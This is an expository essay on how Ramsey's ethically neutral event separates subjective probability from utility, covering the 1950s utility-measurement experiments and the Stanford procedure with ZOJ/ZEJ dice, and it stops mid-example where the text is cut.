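# Separating subjective probability from utility with an ethically neutral event

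## Why a choice does not reveal belief and desire separately

In decision theory, an ethically neutral event is one whose occurrence makes no difference to how much a person values any outcome. A coin toss that nobody cares about would normally qualify. The word "ethically" does not refer to morality here. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey introduced the idea in 1926 as part of a method for measuring how likely a person thinks each outcome is and how much she wants it, which together shape her choices under uncertainty. At Stanford in 1954, the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel turned the method into a laboratory procedure.

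Decision theorists represent belief and desire with numbers. A person's subjective probability for an event, also called her degree of belief, is how likely she takes it to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Her utility for an outcome is how much she wants it. A gamble is an option that gives one outcome if some event happens and another if it does not. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Most of this literature uses the theory that people choose as if they were picking the option with the highest expected utility. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a version in the eighteenth century, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it an axiomatic basis in 1944.

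In *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955) do not try to explain how people came to have their dispositions to choose. They want to infer these dispositions from some of a person's decisions and then predict the person's other decisions.

In this theory, utility is measured on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so calling one outcome "twice as good" as another is meaningless, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Ratios of differences are meaningful, however. If three outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 3, the step from the second to the third is twice the step from the first to the second, and this remains true if we multiply every utility by 7 and add 100. The utility function is therefore unique up to a positive linear transformation. An experimenter may pick any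 two outcomes and assign them any two numbers, as long as the preferred outcome gets the higher one, but must then discover the utilities of the other outcomes.

### Two unknowns in one equation

Suppose a woman is indifferent between 4 dollars for sure and a gamble that pays 10 dollars if event E happens and nothing otherwise. Write p for her subjective probability of E and u for her utility function, and set u(0) = 0. If she maximizes expected utility, her indifference means that

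u(4) = p × u(10).

If her utility is linear in money, so that each extra dollar adds the same amount, then 4 = 10p and p is 0.40. If her utility is the square root of money, so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before, then 2 = 3.162p and p is about 0.63. The same choice could therefore come from a doubtful person who values every dollar equally or a fairly confident one who values the first few dollars most.

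These are only two of the possibilities. If u(x) is x raised to some positive power a, the equation gives p = 0.4 to the power a, and by choosing a we can get any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Repeating the question with bigger prizes does not help. Suppose she is indifferent between 8 dollars for sure and a 20-dollar prize on E, between 40 dollars for sure and a 100-dollar prize on E, and so on, with the sure amount always 40 percent of the prize. Every positive power a fits all of those answers, each with a different p.

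Asking about the opposite event would tell the two women apart, since the linear woman would swap a 10-dollar prize on not-E for 6 dollars and the square-root woman would swap it for about 1.35 dollars. But this works only because we allowed utility so few shapes. If utility may take any rising shape, each new sure amount adds an unknown utility along with a new equation. An exception arises when a woman names the same sure amount for the bet on E and the bet on not-E. Then, if she does not care about E for its own sake, she must think E exactly as likely as not, whatever her utilities are. Ramsey used this exception.

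Before the Stanford work, experimenters mostly got round the problem by fixing one of the two unknowns by assumption.

### Assuming the probabilities: Mosteller and Nogee

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already indicated how to measure utility when the probabilities are known. Ivan Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, a history of the early experiments, gives the example of a person who is indifferent between 600 dollars for sure and a gamble that pays 1,000 dollars with probability 0.6 and 500 dollars with probability 0.4. If 500 dollars has utility 0 and 1,000 dollars has utility 1, then 600 dollars must have utility 0.6, which is the gamble's probability of paying 1,000 dollars.

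In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, Mosteller and Nogee (1951) tried to measure utility from choices people made with real money. As of 1955, Davidson and colleagues knew of no other published experiment designed to measure utility on an interval scale from actual decisions.

The bets used a form of poker dice. The experimenters showed a card with a five-number hand, such as 66431, a pair of sixes. A subject could refuse the bet, in which case no money changed hands, or accept it and have five dice rolled. If the dice beat the hand, as 22263 (three of a kind) would, he won the amount on the card. Otherwise he lost 5 cents. Subjects received a dollar to play with at the start of each hour. They sat in groups of four or five but decided individually, and they knew the true odds for every hand. According to The Harvard Crimson's *'Roll' em!' Cry Soc. Rel. Guinea Pigs*, a news report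 from the time, half of the offers paid less than a fair bet would.

Indifference is hard to observe, because a subject either takes a bet or doesn't. Mosteller and Nogee borrowed a solution from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who had noticed that people comparing, say, the brightness of two lights give different answers on different occasions. They offered the same bet repeatedly and counted a subject as indifferent when he accepted it half the time. To find that point, they held the odds of a hand fixed and varied the winnings, reasoning that most people have a better feel for amounts of money than for probabilities.

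At that point the expected utility of accepting equals the utility of refusing. With p for the probability of beating the hand and x for the winnings at the balance point,

u(0¢) = p × u(x) + (1 − p) × u(−5¢).

Two utilities are free, so Mosteller and Nogee set u(0¢) = 0 and u(−5¢) = −1. The equation then reduces to

u(x) = (1 − p) / p,

which is simply the odds against winning. So the choice of hands settled in advance which utility levels the experiment would locate, and the subject's behaviour supplied the amount of money that belonged at each level. There were seven hands:

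| Chance of beating the hand | Utility of the winnings at the balance point | Winnings that would make the bet fair |
|---|---|---|
| 66.67% | 0.50 | 2.5¢ |
| 49.75% | 1.01 | 5.1¢ |
| 33.22% | 2.01 | 10.1¢ |
| 16.67% | 5.00 | 25¢ |
| 8.95% | 10.17 | 51¢ |
| 4.71% | 20.24 | $1.01 |
| 0.98% | 101.32 | $5.07 |

A person with correct beliefs and linear utility would exactly match the fair amounts in the last column. Each subject's curve had nine points, including the two arbitrary ones.

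Moscati counts fifteen subjects in the experiment, ten Harvard undergraduates and five men from the Massachusetts National Guard, while Davidson and colleagues say that fourteen completed it, nine of them undergraduates. The student missing from the second count is probably the one whose behaviour was "so erratic that no utility curve at all could be found for him", in Mosteller and Nogee's words as Moscati quotes them.

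The students' curves tended to be concave, with each extra cent adding less utility than the last, while the guardsmen's tended to be convex, with each extra cent adding more. In the second part of the experiment, Mosteller and Nogee used each man's curve to predict whether he would accept more complicated bets called doublet hands. Each bet showed two hands at once and paid one amount for beating only the weaker hand and another for beating both. The predictions were in the right general direction, though less accurate than the experimenters had hoped. They concluded that measuring utility by experiment is feasible, and that it is "not unreasonable" to think that people maximize expected utility.

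### Assuming the utilities: Preston and Baratta

All of those curves depend on the p in the equation being the subject's own probability. Mosteller and Nogee used the true odds and knew that this was an assumption. Davidson and colleagues credit them with observing that one could just as plausibly assume that utility is linear in money and use the same data to solve for the subjective probabilities.

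Suppose a student who would lose a nickel on the one-in-six hand accepts it half the time when it pays 35 cents, though 25 would be fair. On Mosteller and Nogee's reading, 35 cents has utility 5 for him. Linear utility would make it 7, since 35 cents is seven nickels, so we conclude that his utility flattens out as winnings grow. On the other reading, 35 cents does have utility 7 and p is 1/8, so he values money linearly but is pessimistic about dice. If a guardsman were content with 20 cents for the same hand, he would have either a convex utility curve or a belief that he will win one time in five.

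The Harvard Crimson reported Mosteller's view that the dollar meant more to the guardsmen than to the students, and that the guardsmen, unlike the students, would play against adverse odds once the sum became interesting to them. That may be right, but it attributes the whole difference between the groups to utility. The bets would look the same if the guardsmen had been more hopeful about the dice, which is possible even if they were told the odds, because they may not have decided by them.

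Preston and Baratta (1948) had taken the second route a few years earlier in *An Experimental Study of the Auction-Value of an Uncertain Outcome*, which studied what an uncertain prize is worth at auction. If utility is linear, dividing the price by the prize gives the subjective probability, so someone who will pay at most 10 cents for a chance at a dollar has a subjective probability of 0.10 for winning it. On this assumption, bettors seemed to overvalue low probabilities and undervalue high ones, a pattern that Moscati also reports from Richard Griffith's 1949 study of betting behaviour.

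The result is open to the reverse of the doubt about Mosteller and Nogee. If the true chance in that example was 5 percent, the bidder may have thought it was 10 percent. Or he may have believed the 5 percent and valued the 90 cents he stood to gain at nineteen times the 10 cents he stood to lose, rather than the nine times that linear utility implies. When a probability curve is computed by assuming linear utility, any curvature in the actual utility will show up in the probability curve.

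There is some evidence that at least one of the two assumptions is false. If subjective probabilities matched the true ones and utility were linear in money, a person who maximizes expected utility would always take the option with the higher actuarial value, the average money payoff calculated from the true odds. Mosteller and Nogee's subjects could have done this without any arithmetic, because a card showed them whether each offer was above, below or equal to the value of not playing. Davidson and colleagues point out that none of them always did, but this behaviour does not show which assumption to give up.

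### The Stanford criticisms

Davidson, Siegel and Suppes began their own work hoping to improve on Mosteller and Nogee, and they had three complaints about the earlier design. One was that it assumed subjects believed the stated odds. The other two would remain even if every subject had believed those odds exactly.

The first objection was that nobody had checked whether the numbers formed an interval scale. Putting a balance point into the equation always produces a number, but further choices are needed to show that the differences between such numbers mean anything. Suppose the method assigns four outcomes A, B, C and D the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. The step from A to B should equal the step from C to D, and the step from A to C should be twice the step from C to D. Each of these claims implies something about which gambles the person will choose. For instance, if she takes heads and tails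 to be equally likely, she should be indifferent between a coin toss for A or D and a coin toss for B or C, because both pairs add up to 3. If she isn't, it is hard to say what the original numbers measure.

Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage described a test of this kind in 1948. Moscati applies it to the person from the earlier example, for whom 500, 600 and 1,000 dollars had utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1. Suppose she is also indifferent between 1,000 dollars for sure and a gamble giving 10,000 dollars with probability 0.2 and 500 otherwise. Then 10,000 dollars has a utility of 5 for her. She should therefore be indifferent between 600 dollars and a gamble giving 10,000 dollars with probability 0.12 and 500 otherwise, since 0.12 × 5 = 0.6.

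Moscati treats the doublet hands as Mosteller's way of carrying out this strategy, which makes the Stanford complaint look a little harsh. Predicting new choices from old utilities is the right sort of check, but the results were mixed. Davidson and colleagues also say that the published article does not specify exactly what the predictions were, so a reader cannot tell how much they would have supported an interval scale even if they had all come true.

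The second complaint concerns the option of refusing. In almost every choice one side was a gamble and the other was sitting out. If people enjoy playing, or dislike it, that feeling attaches to one side only and goes straight into the utility numbers. To see how much it could matter, let the pleasure of taking part be worth 0.1, a tenth of the pain of losing a nickel. At the balance point of the one-in-six hand the winnings then have a true utility of 4.4, where Mosteller and Nogee's equation gives 5. For the easiest hand the true figure is 0.35 and the equation gives 0.5. So the error is not a constant stretch that the arbitrary unit could soak up; it bends the curve. The Stanford team's remedy was to have subjects choose mostly between two gambles, so that the pleasure of playing falls on both sides and largely cancels. (Mosteller and Nogee did include some comparisons between two uncertain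 options. Their predictions there did slightly better than predictions from average money value.)

The third complaint is about the probabilities, and a successful consistency check would not answer it. Suppose a person taking the Friedman and Savage test hears the stated chances 0.60, 0.20 and 0.12 but feels them as 0.55, 0.24 and 0.132. Her first indifference then means that 600 dollars has utility 0.55, and her second that 10,000 dollars has utility 1/0.24, or about 4.17. In the final gamble 0.132 × 4.17 comes to 0.55, so she is indifferent as predicted and passes the test. The experimenter records utilities of 0.6 and 5, and both are wrong. These felt probabilities were picked to make the sums work, and a wider set of gambles would probably reveal the error, but the example shows that agreement with a handful of predictions can't by itself confirm the assumed odds.

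Ward Edwards, another of Mosteller's doctoral students, made the same point in psychology. His experiments in the early 1950s suggested that bettors' subjective probabilities differ from the objective ones, and he wrote in 1953 that this had serious implications for Mosteller and Nogee's curves and for von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utility. Edwards neither assumed that utility is linear in money nor tried to put numbers on the subjective probabilities. He claimed to have shown, independently of utility, that people "prefer" some probabilities to others, but Davidson and colleagues doubted that anyone could conclude this without knowing the utilities.

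They saw no more reason to accept one assumption than the other, and thought a theory of decision should start without either. Their own experiment therefore needed an event whose subjective probability they could establish from choices alone, before they knew any of the subject's utilities for money.

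## Ramsey's procedure of 1926

Ramsey had described how to find such an event almost thirty years earlier in *Truth and Probability*, an essay written in 1926 and published in 1931, the year after his death. He wanted to show that the laws of probability are a logic of partial belief, which people can use to check whether their partial beliefs are consistent, as they use ordinary logic to check their full beliefs. First he had to explain what it means to believe something to degree two-thirds, a phrase he thought had no precise meaning without a specified way to measure belief.

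The economist John Maynard Keynes had argued in 1921 that a probability is an objective logical relation between propositions and that people can perceive this relation. Ramsey answered that he perceived no such relations. He suspected that nobody else did either, because people agreed so little about which relation held between any two propositions. He accepted that physicists could treat probabilities as frequencies, which are different from people's beliefs.

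### Belief as a basis of action

Ramsey thought it plainly wrong to measure a belief by the strength of the feeling of conviction that comes with it. People don't feel strongly about things they take for granted, he argued, yet those are the things they believe most firmly. He also doubted that feelings come in suitable units. The only unit he could think of was the smallest difference a person can notice, and he saw no reason why there should be as many noticeable steps between beliefs of 1/3 and 1/2 as between beliefs of 2/3 and 5/6, although both gaps are one-sixth.

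Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, thinks Ramsey dismissed feelings too quickly. Ramsey doesn't mention that the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a former Cambridge student, had published a theory in 1921 of how to measure sensations using thresholds. This is a fair complaint about Ramsey's reading, but Wiener's theory would only have given Ramsey a scale of feelings. Ramsey would still have needed to show that people with stronger feelings bet at longer odds.

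Ramsey took the degree of a belief to be "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". A belief of degree 1/3, for example, would lead someone to bet at two to one. The idea is still current. In *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (2024), Elliott treats degrees of belief as attitudes that can affect what a person does without her being aware of them.

The traditional way to measure a person's belief is to propose a bet and find the lowest odds the person will accept. Ramsey called this method fundamentally sound but inexact. An extra pound means less to someone who already has many, so the odds in money differ from the odds in utility. Some people also love the excitement of betting, while others hate it. Both problems came up again in experiments of the 1940s and 1950s. Ramsey added that merely proposing a bet may change the person's opinion.

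Ramsey kept the bet but replaced the money with outcomes of any kind, measured by how much the person wants them. To do this, he assumed that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they desire, and in particular that they maximize expected utility. He specified that "good" meant only what a person desires, which need not be pleasant or moral.

### The crossroads

In his first illustration, Ramsey takes the utilities as known. A traveller at a crossroads sets off along the road he thinks is probably right, then sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The more confident he is, the shorter the distance he will walk to ask, so we can measure his confidence by the greatest distance he would walk.

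Let r be the utility of arriving at the right place, w the utility of arriving at the wrong one, f(d) the inconvenience of walking a distance d to ask, and p his degree of belief that he is on the right road. If he doesn't ask, his expected utility is

p × r + (1 − p) × w.

If he does ask, he is sure to arrive at the right place but has to make the detour, so he gets r − f(d). At the greatest distance he would go, these are equal. So f(d) = (1 − p)(r − w), which gives

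p = 1 − f(d) / (r − w).

Suppose the right destination is worth 10 units more to him than the wrong one, and each hundred yards he walks across the field reduces his utility by 1 unit. If he would walk at most 300 yards, his degree of belief is 0.7. If he would walk at most 50 yards, it is 0.95.

But this calculation has the same two unknowns as before, since the man who stops at 50 yards may be very sure of his road or may hate walking through wet fields. Subtracting the unpleasantness of the walk from the value of arriving also assumes that good and bad things add up like sums of money. Ramsey wanted to avoid that assumption and to measure utilities before he knew any other degree of belief.

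### Conditions that people care about

Ramsey began by ranking outcomes. He wrote that if we had the power of the Almighty, and could persuade someone of it, we could offer her whole courses of the world and see which ones she preferred. In a simpler example, a woman has won a prize draw and will get a week in Rome, Vienna, Edinburgh or Bath next spring, or nothing. She prefers these outcomes in that order. We can't tell from her ranking whether Rome is a bigger improvement on Vienna than Vienna is on Edinburgh. To find out, we have to offer her gambles, such as Rome if some proposition P is true and nothing if it is false.

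However, she may care whether P is true. *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* (Elliott 2017) gives an example in which the outcomes are having a puppy and having a kitten, and P is the proposition that puppies spread disease but kittens do not. How much someone wants the puppy depends on whether P is true.

Suppose a puppy is worth 12 to her if puppies are safe and 2 if they spread disease (P), while a kitten is worth 6 either way. She thinks P exactly as likely as not, so the puppy has an expected utility of 7 and she prefers it to the kitten. Now she compares two gambles. "Puppy if P, kitten if not" is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 4, and "kitten if P, puppy if not" is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 12 = 9, so she strongly prefers the second. An observer who knew only that she likes puppies better than kittens would wrongly conclude that she thinks P unlikely.

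The expected utility of "A if P, B if not" is therefore really

p × u(A and P) + (1 − p) × u(B and not-P),

and we can only replace u(A and P) with u(A) if P makes no difference to how much she wants A.

Ramsey called a proposition ethically neutral for a person if any two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true have equal value for her. He took from Ludwig Wittgenstein the view that all propositions are built out of "atomic" ones that can be true or false independently of each other, and he counted a complex proposition as neutral only if all its atomic parts were. Few philosophers now accept Wittgenstein's view, and Elliott offers a definition that does without it: P is ethically neutral for a person if, for every outcome compatible with both P and not-P, she is indifferent between the outcome alone, the outcome with P, and the outcome with not-P. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's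 Representation Theorem*, suggests a dust storm on Mars as an example, since it affects none of his earthly concerns. Philosophers dispute whether any proposition is neutral with respect to every outcome, but we can assume for now that "the coin lands heads" is.

### The swap test

We do not assume that the coin is fair, or that the woman believes it is. We offer her a choice between these two gambles:

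- Rome if the coin lands heads, nothing if it lands tails
- nothing if the coin lands heads, Rome if it lands tails

If a person prefers a trip to Rome to nothing, but is indifferent between winning the trip on heads and winning it on tails, Ramsey defines her degree of belief in heads as one half. We can call this the swap test, because it depends on whether she minds swapping the two prizes.

To see why it works, let p be her degree of belief in heads. Since heads is ethically neutral, her indifference means that

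p × u(Rome) + (1 − p) × u(nothing) = p × u(nothing) + (1 − p) × u(Rome).

Collecting the terms on one side gives

(2p − 1) × (u(Rome) − u(nothing)) = 0.

The second bracket isn't zero, because she prefers Rome to nothing. So 2p − 1 must be zero, and p is one half. This requires knowing only that she prefers Rome to nothing, not by how much. If she had thought heads 60 percent likely, she would have chosen to have Rome on heads, however small the difference between the prizes. In *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, MacBride, Marion and colleagues (2023) go through this algebra with the proposition's possible effect on each prize included, and show where ethical neutrality removes it.

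The test requires outcomes that don't settle how the coin lands. Ramsey first described outcomes as complete possible worlds, but a complete world includes the result of the toss. If the coin lands heads in a world, we can't offer the woman that world on condition that the coin lands tails. As Elliott points out, this is why Ramsey added in a footnote that the outcomes must be incomplete enough to be compatible with both P and not-P.

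Ramsey says he will assume by an axiom that a proposition that passes the test with one pair of unequal prizes will pass it with every such pair. Elliott observes that this axiom is missing from Ramsey's list and doesn't seem to follow from the others. Without it, the proposition about the coin might pass the test when the woman's prizes are Rome and nothing, but fail when they are Vienna and Bath. It would then be unclear what she believes about the coin.

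### A scale of utility

With a neutral, half-believed proposition P we can compare differences in utility. Take four outcomes A, B, C and D, and suppose the woman is indifferent between "A if P, D if not" and "B if P, C if not". Each outcome has a probability of one half, so

½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C).

Doubling both sides and moving two terms across gives

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D).

Ramsey uses an ethically neutral event that the agent considers as likely to happen as not. Suppose she is indifferent between a gamble that gives her A if the event happens and D if it doesn't, and one that gives her B if it happens and C if it doesn't. Ramsey then defines the difference in value between A and B as equal to the difference between C and D. Her degrees of belief don't affect this comparison, because she considers both outcomes of each gamble equally likely.

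If B and C are the same outcome, that outcome must be halfway between A and D. Bradley uses this to build the scale by repeated halving. Suppose getting nothing has a utility of 0 and a week in Rome has a utility of 1. The first step is to find a prize that the woman finds exactly as good as a coin toss between the two. If that prize is Edinburgh, its utility is 0.5. If she then finds Vienna exactly as good as a toss between Rome and Edinburgh, and Bath exactly as good as a toss between Edinburgh and nothing, Vienna has a utility of 0.75 and Bath 0.25. After ten rounds of halving, the marks would be less than a thousandth apart.

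The scale also extends in both directions. If she is indifferent between a week in Rome for sure and a toss between a month in Rome and nothing, the month has a utility of 2. If she is indifferent between nothing and a toss between the week in Rome and a week of flu, the flu has a utility of −1.

### The eight axioms

This only works if a person's preferences are orderly enough, and if there are enough outcomes to fill the scale. Ramsey listed eight axioms to guarantee this. In the order that Elliott gives them, with "value" standing for a set of outcomes the person likes equally, they are:

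1. There is at least one ethically neutral proposition that the person half believes. Without it, we couldn't define equal differences, and most of the other axioms would have no content.
2. It doesn't matter which neutral, half-believed proposition we use. If two gambles on the coin are equally good, the same prizes are equally good when they depend on another such proposition. Also, if the difference between A and B equals the difference between C and D, she prefers A to B exactly when she prefers C to D. Together these keep the definition of equal differences coherent.
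3. If she is indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z, she is indifferent between X and Z.
4. If the difference between A and B equals that between C and D, and the difference between C and D equals that between E and F, then the difference between A and B equals that between E and F. This lets us compare differences with one another as we compare lengths.
5. For any outcomes A, B and C, there is exactly one value D such that the difference between A and D equals the difference between B and C. We can therefore mark off any difference from any starting point.
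6. There is exactly one value halfway between any two outcomes. This allows us to keep halving, and it implies that there are infinitely many outcomes.
7. "Any progression has a limit (ordinal)." Ramsey calls this an axiom of continuity and doesn't explain it. Elliott's guess is that every gamble must be exactly as good as some sure outcome.
8. An "Archimedean axiom", which Ramsey names without stating. It was probably meant to exclude outcomes so good or so bad that no finite number of ordinary steps would reach them.

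The fourth axiom is a claim about what people will choose. The woman was indifferent between Vienna and a toss between Rome and Edinburgh, so the step from Vienna to Rome equals the step from Edinburgh to Vienna. Suppose she is also indifferent between Edinburgh and a toss between Vienna and Bath. Then the step from Bath to Edinburgh equals the other two. By the axiom, she must be indifferent between "Rome if heads, Bath if tails" and "Vienna if heads, Edinburgh if tails". If she isn't, she fails the kind of check that the Stanford team found missing from Mosteller and Nogee's work.

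Ramsey stated without proof that preferences obeying the axioms can be represented on an interval scale. Bradley reconstructs the argument using a theory of measurement that originated with the German mathematician Otto Hölder. The axioms make differences in value behave like differences between real numbers, so the utility function follows from Hölder's theory. Bradley thinks Ramsey would have known Hölder's work. Suppes thinks this is unlikely, but he agrees that the axioms are essentially correct.

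All eight of Ramsey's axioms are about utility. He gave none for belief, because he could calculate degrees of belief from the utilities. Bradley argues that we should read the axioms as conditions for measurement rather than as rules that every reasonable person must follow. Someone who doubts that it is rational to maximize expected utility has little reason to accept the fourth axiom. By contrast, one of the axioms in the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory is attractive on its own. Under this axiom, if two actions lead to the same outcome when an event C happens, a person should choose the one with the better outcome when C doesn't happen.

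### From utility to belief

We can now measure the woman's belief in any proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Suppose first that she doesn't care about the weather. We look for a prize that is exactly as good to her as "Rome if it rains, nothing if it stays dry", and find that it is Vienna. With p for her degree of belief in rain,

0.75 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0,

so p is 0.75. More generally, if she is indifferent between C for sure and "A if P, B if not", and not between A and B, then

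p = (u(C) − u(B)) / (u(A) − u(B)).

Her degree of belief is a ratio of two differences in utility, so our choice of zero and unit doesn't affect it.

At this stage P no longer has to be ethically neutral, but Ramsey requires A to include the truth of P and B its falsity. Suppose the woman is giving a garden party tomorrow, and let the scale run from 0 for no prize and a dry party to 1 for Rome and a dry party. The gamble gives her Rome and a ruined party, worth 0.8, if it rains, and no prize and a dry party if it doesn't. If she finds this gamble as good as a fully described outcome worth 0.6, her degree of belief in rain is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75 as before. Someone who forgot about the party would value Rome at 1 and calculate 0.6. The swap test couldn't use these outcomes, because it requires each prize to be available both with P and without it.

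Ramsey had to assume that the ratio is the same whichever outcomes we choose. If the woman's degree of belief in rain is 0.75 and she doesn't care about the weather, then "Rome if it rains, Edinburgh if it stays dry" should be worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 to her. If she instead valued it the same as Vienna, the formula would give (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, so she would have no single degree of belief in rain.

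*Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) points out that we can take this formula either as a definition of subjective probability or as a way of measuring something that exists independently of the formula. Interpreters differ on which Ramsey intended. Elliott sees in Ramsey some sympathy for the view that a quantity is whatever its measuring procedure yields. Bradley denies that Ramsey held that view, since Ramsey needed a rich theory of belief and desire before he could design any procedure. I think Ramsey's description of a degree of belief as a causal property supports Bradley's reading more than his remarks about measurement support Elliott's.

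### Conditional belief and the multiplication law

Ramsey also defined the degree of belief in one proposition given another, which is roughly the odds at which a person would bet on Q if the bet were called off should P be false. Let P be that it rains tomorrow and Q that the woman's train is late. She compares two options:

- C if it rains, D if it stays dry
- A if it rains and the train is late, B if it rains and the train is on time, D if it stays dry

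She gets D in dry weather whichever option she takes, so only the rainy cases can affect her choice. If she is indifferent, her degree of belief in a late train given rain is (u(C) − u(B)) / (u(A) − u(B)), the same ratio as before.

Ramsey warned that someone's degree of belief in a proposition given P may differ from the degree to which she would believe it if she learned that P was true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* gives the example of someone about to pick a card and look at it, from a pile with two red kings and one black one. Her degree of belief that the card will be red, given that it is a king, is 2/3. But if she picks a king, she will see its colour, so she won't believe to degree 2/3 that it is red.

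With this definition Ramsey could prove the multiplication law, that the degree of belief in "P and Q" equals the degree of belief in P times the degree of belief in Q given P. His proof links several indifferences together. Here is a simplified version, in which x is the woman's degree of belief in rain, y is her degree of belief in a late train given rain, and the numbers in the gambles are utilities:

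1. By the definition of y, she is indifferent between "y if it rains, 0 if not" and "1 if it rains and the train is late, 0 otherwise".
2. By the definition of x, she is indifferent between "y if it rains, 0 if not" and an outcome worth x × y for sure.
3. Indifference is transitive, so an outcome worth x × y for sure is exactly as good to her as "1 if it rains and the train is late, 0 otherwise". By the ratio formula, her degree of belief in rain and a late train is x × y.

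If x is 0.75 and y is 0.4, her degree of belief that it will rain and the train will be late is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. Her degree of belief that it will rain and the train will be on time is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. The two add up to 0.75, her degree of belief in rain. This addition law holds for any x and y, because xy + x(1 − y) = x.

The proof requires outcomes with the right utilities in every kind of weather, including one worth 0 in which it rains and the train is on time. Ramsey therefore assumed that for any value there is a world with that value in which P is true and another in which P is false. Bradley argues that this assumption is inconsistent with Ramsey's framework. He replaces it with the claim that, however good or bad something is on average, there are imaginable circumstances that would make it better or worse. For example, the woman's punctual train would be worth much less to her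 if it took her to the wrong city.

### The laws of probability as laws of consistency

The simplest law is that degrees of belief in P and not-P add up to 1. Both can be calculated from the same gamble. The woman who found Vienna as good as "Rome if it rains, nothing if it stays dry" believes in rain to degree 0.75 and in dry weather to degree (0.75 − 1) / (0 − 1), or 0.25. To believe in rain to degree 0.75 but in dry weather to degree 0.4, she would have to value the gamble differently when someone described it as "nothing if it stays dry, Rome if it rains".

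Ramsey called the laws of probability laws of consistency because someone who broke them would make choices that depended on how the options were worded, and a clever bettor could exploit her. Suppose she would pay 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 40 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't, and that her utility is linear over such small sums. She would pay $1.15 for the pair and get back a dollar whether or not it rained.

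The laws of probability don't determine how strongly a person should believe that it will rain. She could believe it to degree 0.75 or 0.01, provided that her other beliefs are consistent with that. Ramsey thought that we can also criticize a belief by looking at the habit that produced it. If someone always expects thunder after lightning, the best degree of belief for her to have in thunder is the proportion of cases in which it follows lightning.

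Bradley finds a weakness in the argument for consistency. Ramsey derives the laws of probability from a method that assumes people maximize expected utility, but he says little to defend that assumption. Someone who rejects it can reject the laws too, though the method may still work well for measuring the beliefs of people who fit the theory. According to Cambridge University's description of the 1929 manuscript *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey later gave up the psychological reading of subjective probability and treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximize expected utility.

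### An approximate theory

In 1926 Ramsey said that psychologists had universally discarded that theory, but he thought it "a useful approximation to the truth", especially in people's self-conscious or professional lives. He compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which physicists still use although they know it is false. Elliott takes Ramsey to need even less, only that the theory fits the preferences people form when they are sober, calm and thinking carefully about the options.

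This may also be why Ramsey neither proved that the axioms yield a utility scale nor extended the method to infinitely many alternatives. He said that filling in the details would be like calculating to seven decimal places a result valid only to two.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey raised a more practical difficulty. To measure someone's beliefs in Ramsey's way, we have to convince her that we can make tomorrow sunny if a coin lands heads and snowy if it lands tails. If she believed this, many of her other beliefs would change too, including her beliefs about the weather. Ramsey had made the same objection to ordinary bets, and it applies more strongly to his own method.

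Bradley replies that the subject doesn't have to believe we can deliver the prizes. We can ask her which gamble she would prefer if both were reliable, and infer her degrees of belief from her answers. She has to reflect on her preferences, but she never has to put a number on a belief, which is the kind of introspection Ramsey distrusted. The drawback is that the evidence now consists of what she says she would choose. An experimenter who wants to observe actual choices has to offer prizes he can deliver, and the Stanford team used small sums of money.

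## The Stanford experiment: finding a neutral event and scaling utility

Davidson, Siegel and Suppes planned their experiment in November 1953 and finished it in the first half of 1954. Until then, Suppes had worked on measurement and the foundations of physics. In his autobiographical essay *A Philosopher as Psychologist*, he calls the experiment his first real introduction to psychology and remembers asking Stanford's psychologists how to go about it.

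The three followed Ramsey's procedure, using small sums of money as prizes. They described the work in their 1955 technical report and in a 1957 book, *Decision Making: An Experimental Approach*. Moscati, who cites the book, gives the same main results as the technical report, except for the number of students retested.

### Students gambling with their wages

The team hired nineteen male students through Stanford's Student Employment Service, who expected to spend two hours stapling papers at a dollar an hour. When each student arrived, the experimenter told him that someone had cancelled an appointment for an experiment, and that he could take the place if he was willing to gamble with his two dollars. If he lost the money early, he would have to staple for the rest of the time without pay. Only one student refused. Because nobody could volunteer for the experiment, it didn't attract people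 looking for a chance to gamble.

The students faced less financial risk than they knew, because the team had promised the Employment Service that each would average at least two dollars a session. The team could keep this promise by slipping in offers on which every outcome was a win.

The student sat opposite the experimenter, who read out two gambles on the same event. The student had to take one of them, but he could think for as long as he liked and write the sums down. He rolled the dice himself, and he and the experimenter settled up in poker chips, which he exchanged for cash at the end.

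### The search for a half-believed event

The team first needed an event that would pass the swap test. A coin toss failed in the pilot sessions because most students favoured one side of the coin. They also had favourites when betting on whether a die would land odd or even, and on whether two tossed coins would match. Several other games failed in the same way.

A student who prefers to win on heads may think heads more likely, or he may simply like betting on heads. The experimenter can't tell which from the failed test, and in either case can't use the coin to scale the student's utilities, because the probabilities no longer cancel.

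The team finally made a die with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. They made two more like it, one with WUH and XEQ and one with QUG and QUJ. Psychologists had found that people associate almost nothing with these syllables, so the students had little reason to favour any of them. Siegel's widow wrote in a memoir that the dice were his idea, but Moscati found no evidence for or against this.

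Since the prizes were in whole cents, the team did not look for exact indifference. They offered the two swapped gambles with one extra cent on one side, and the student passed if he always followed the extra cent. For instance, he had to choose the second of these gambles:

- win 5 cents on ZOJ, lose 5 cents on ZEJ
- lose 5 cents on ZOJ, win 6 cents on ZEJ

In another offer the extra cent was on the other side, and again he had to choose the second gamble:

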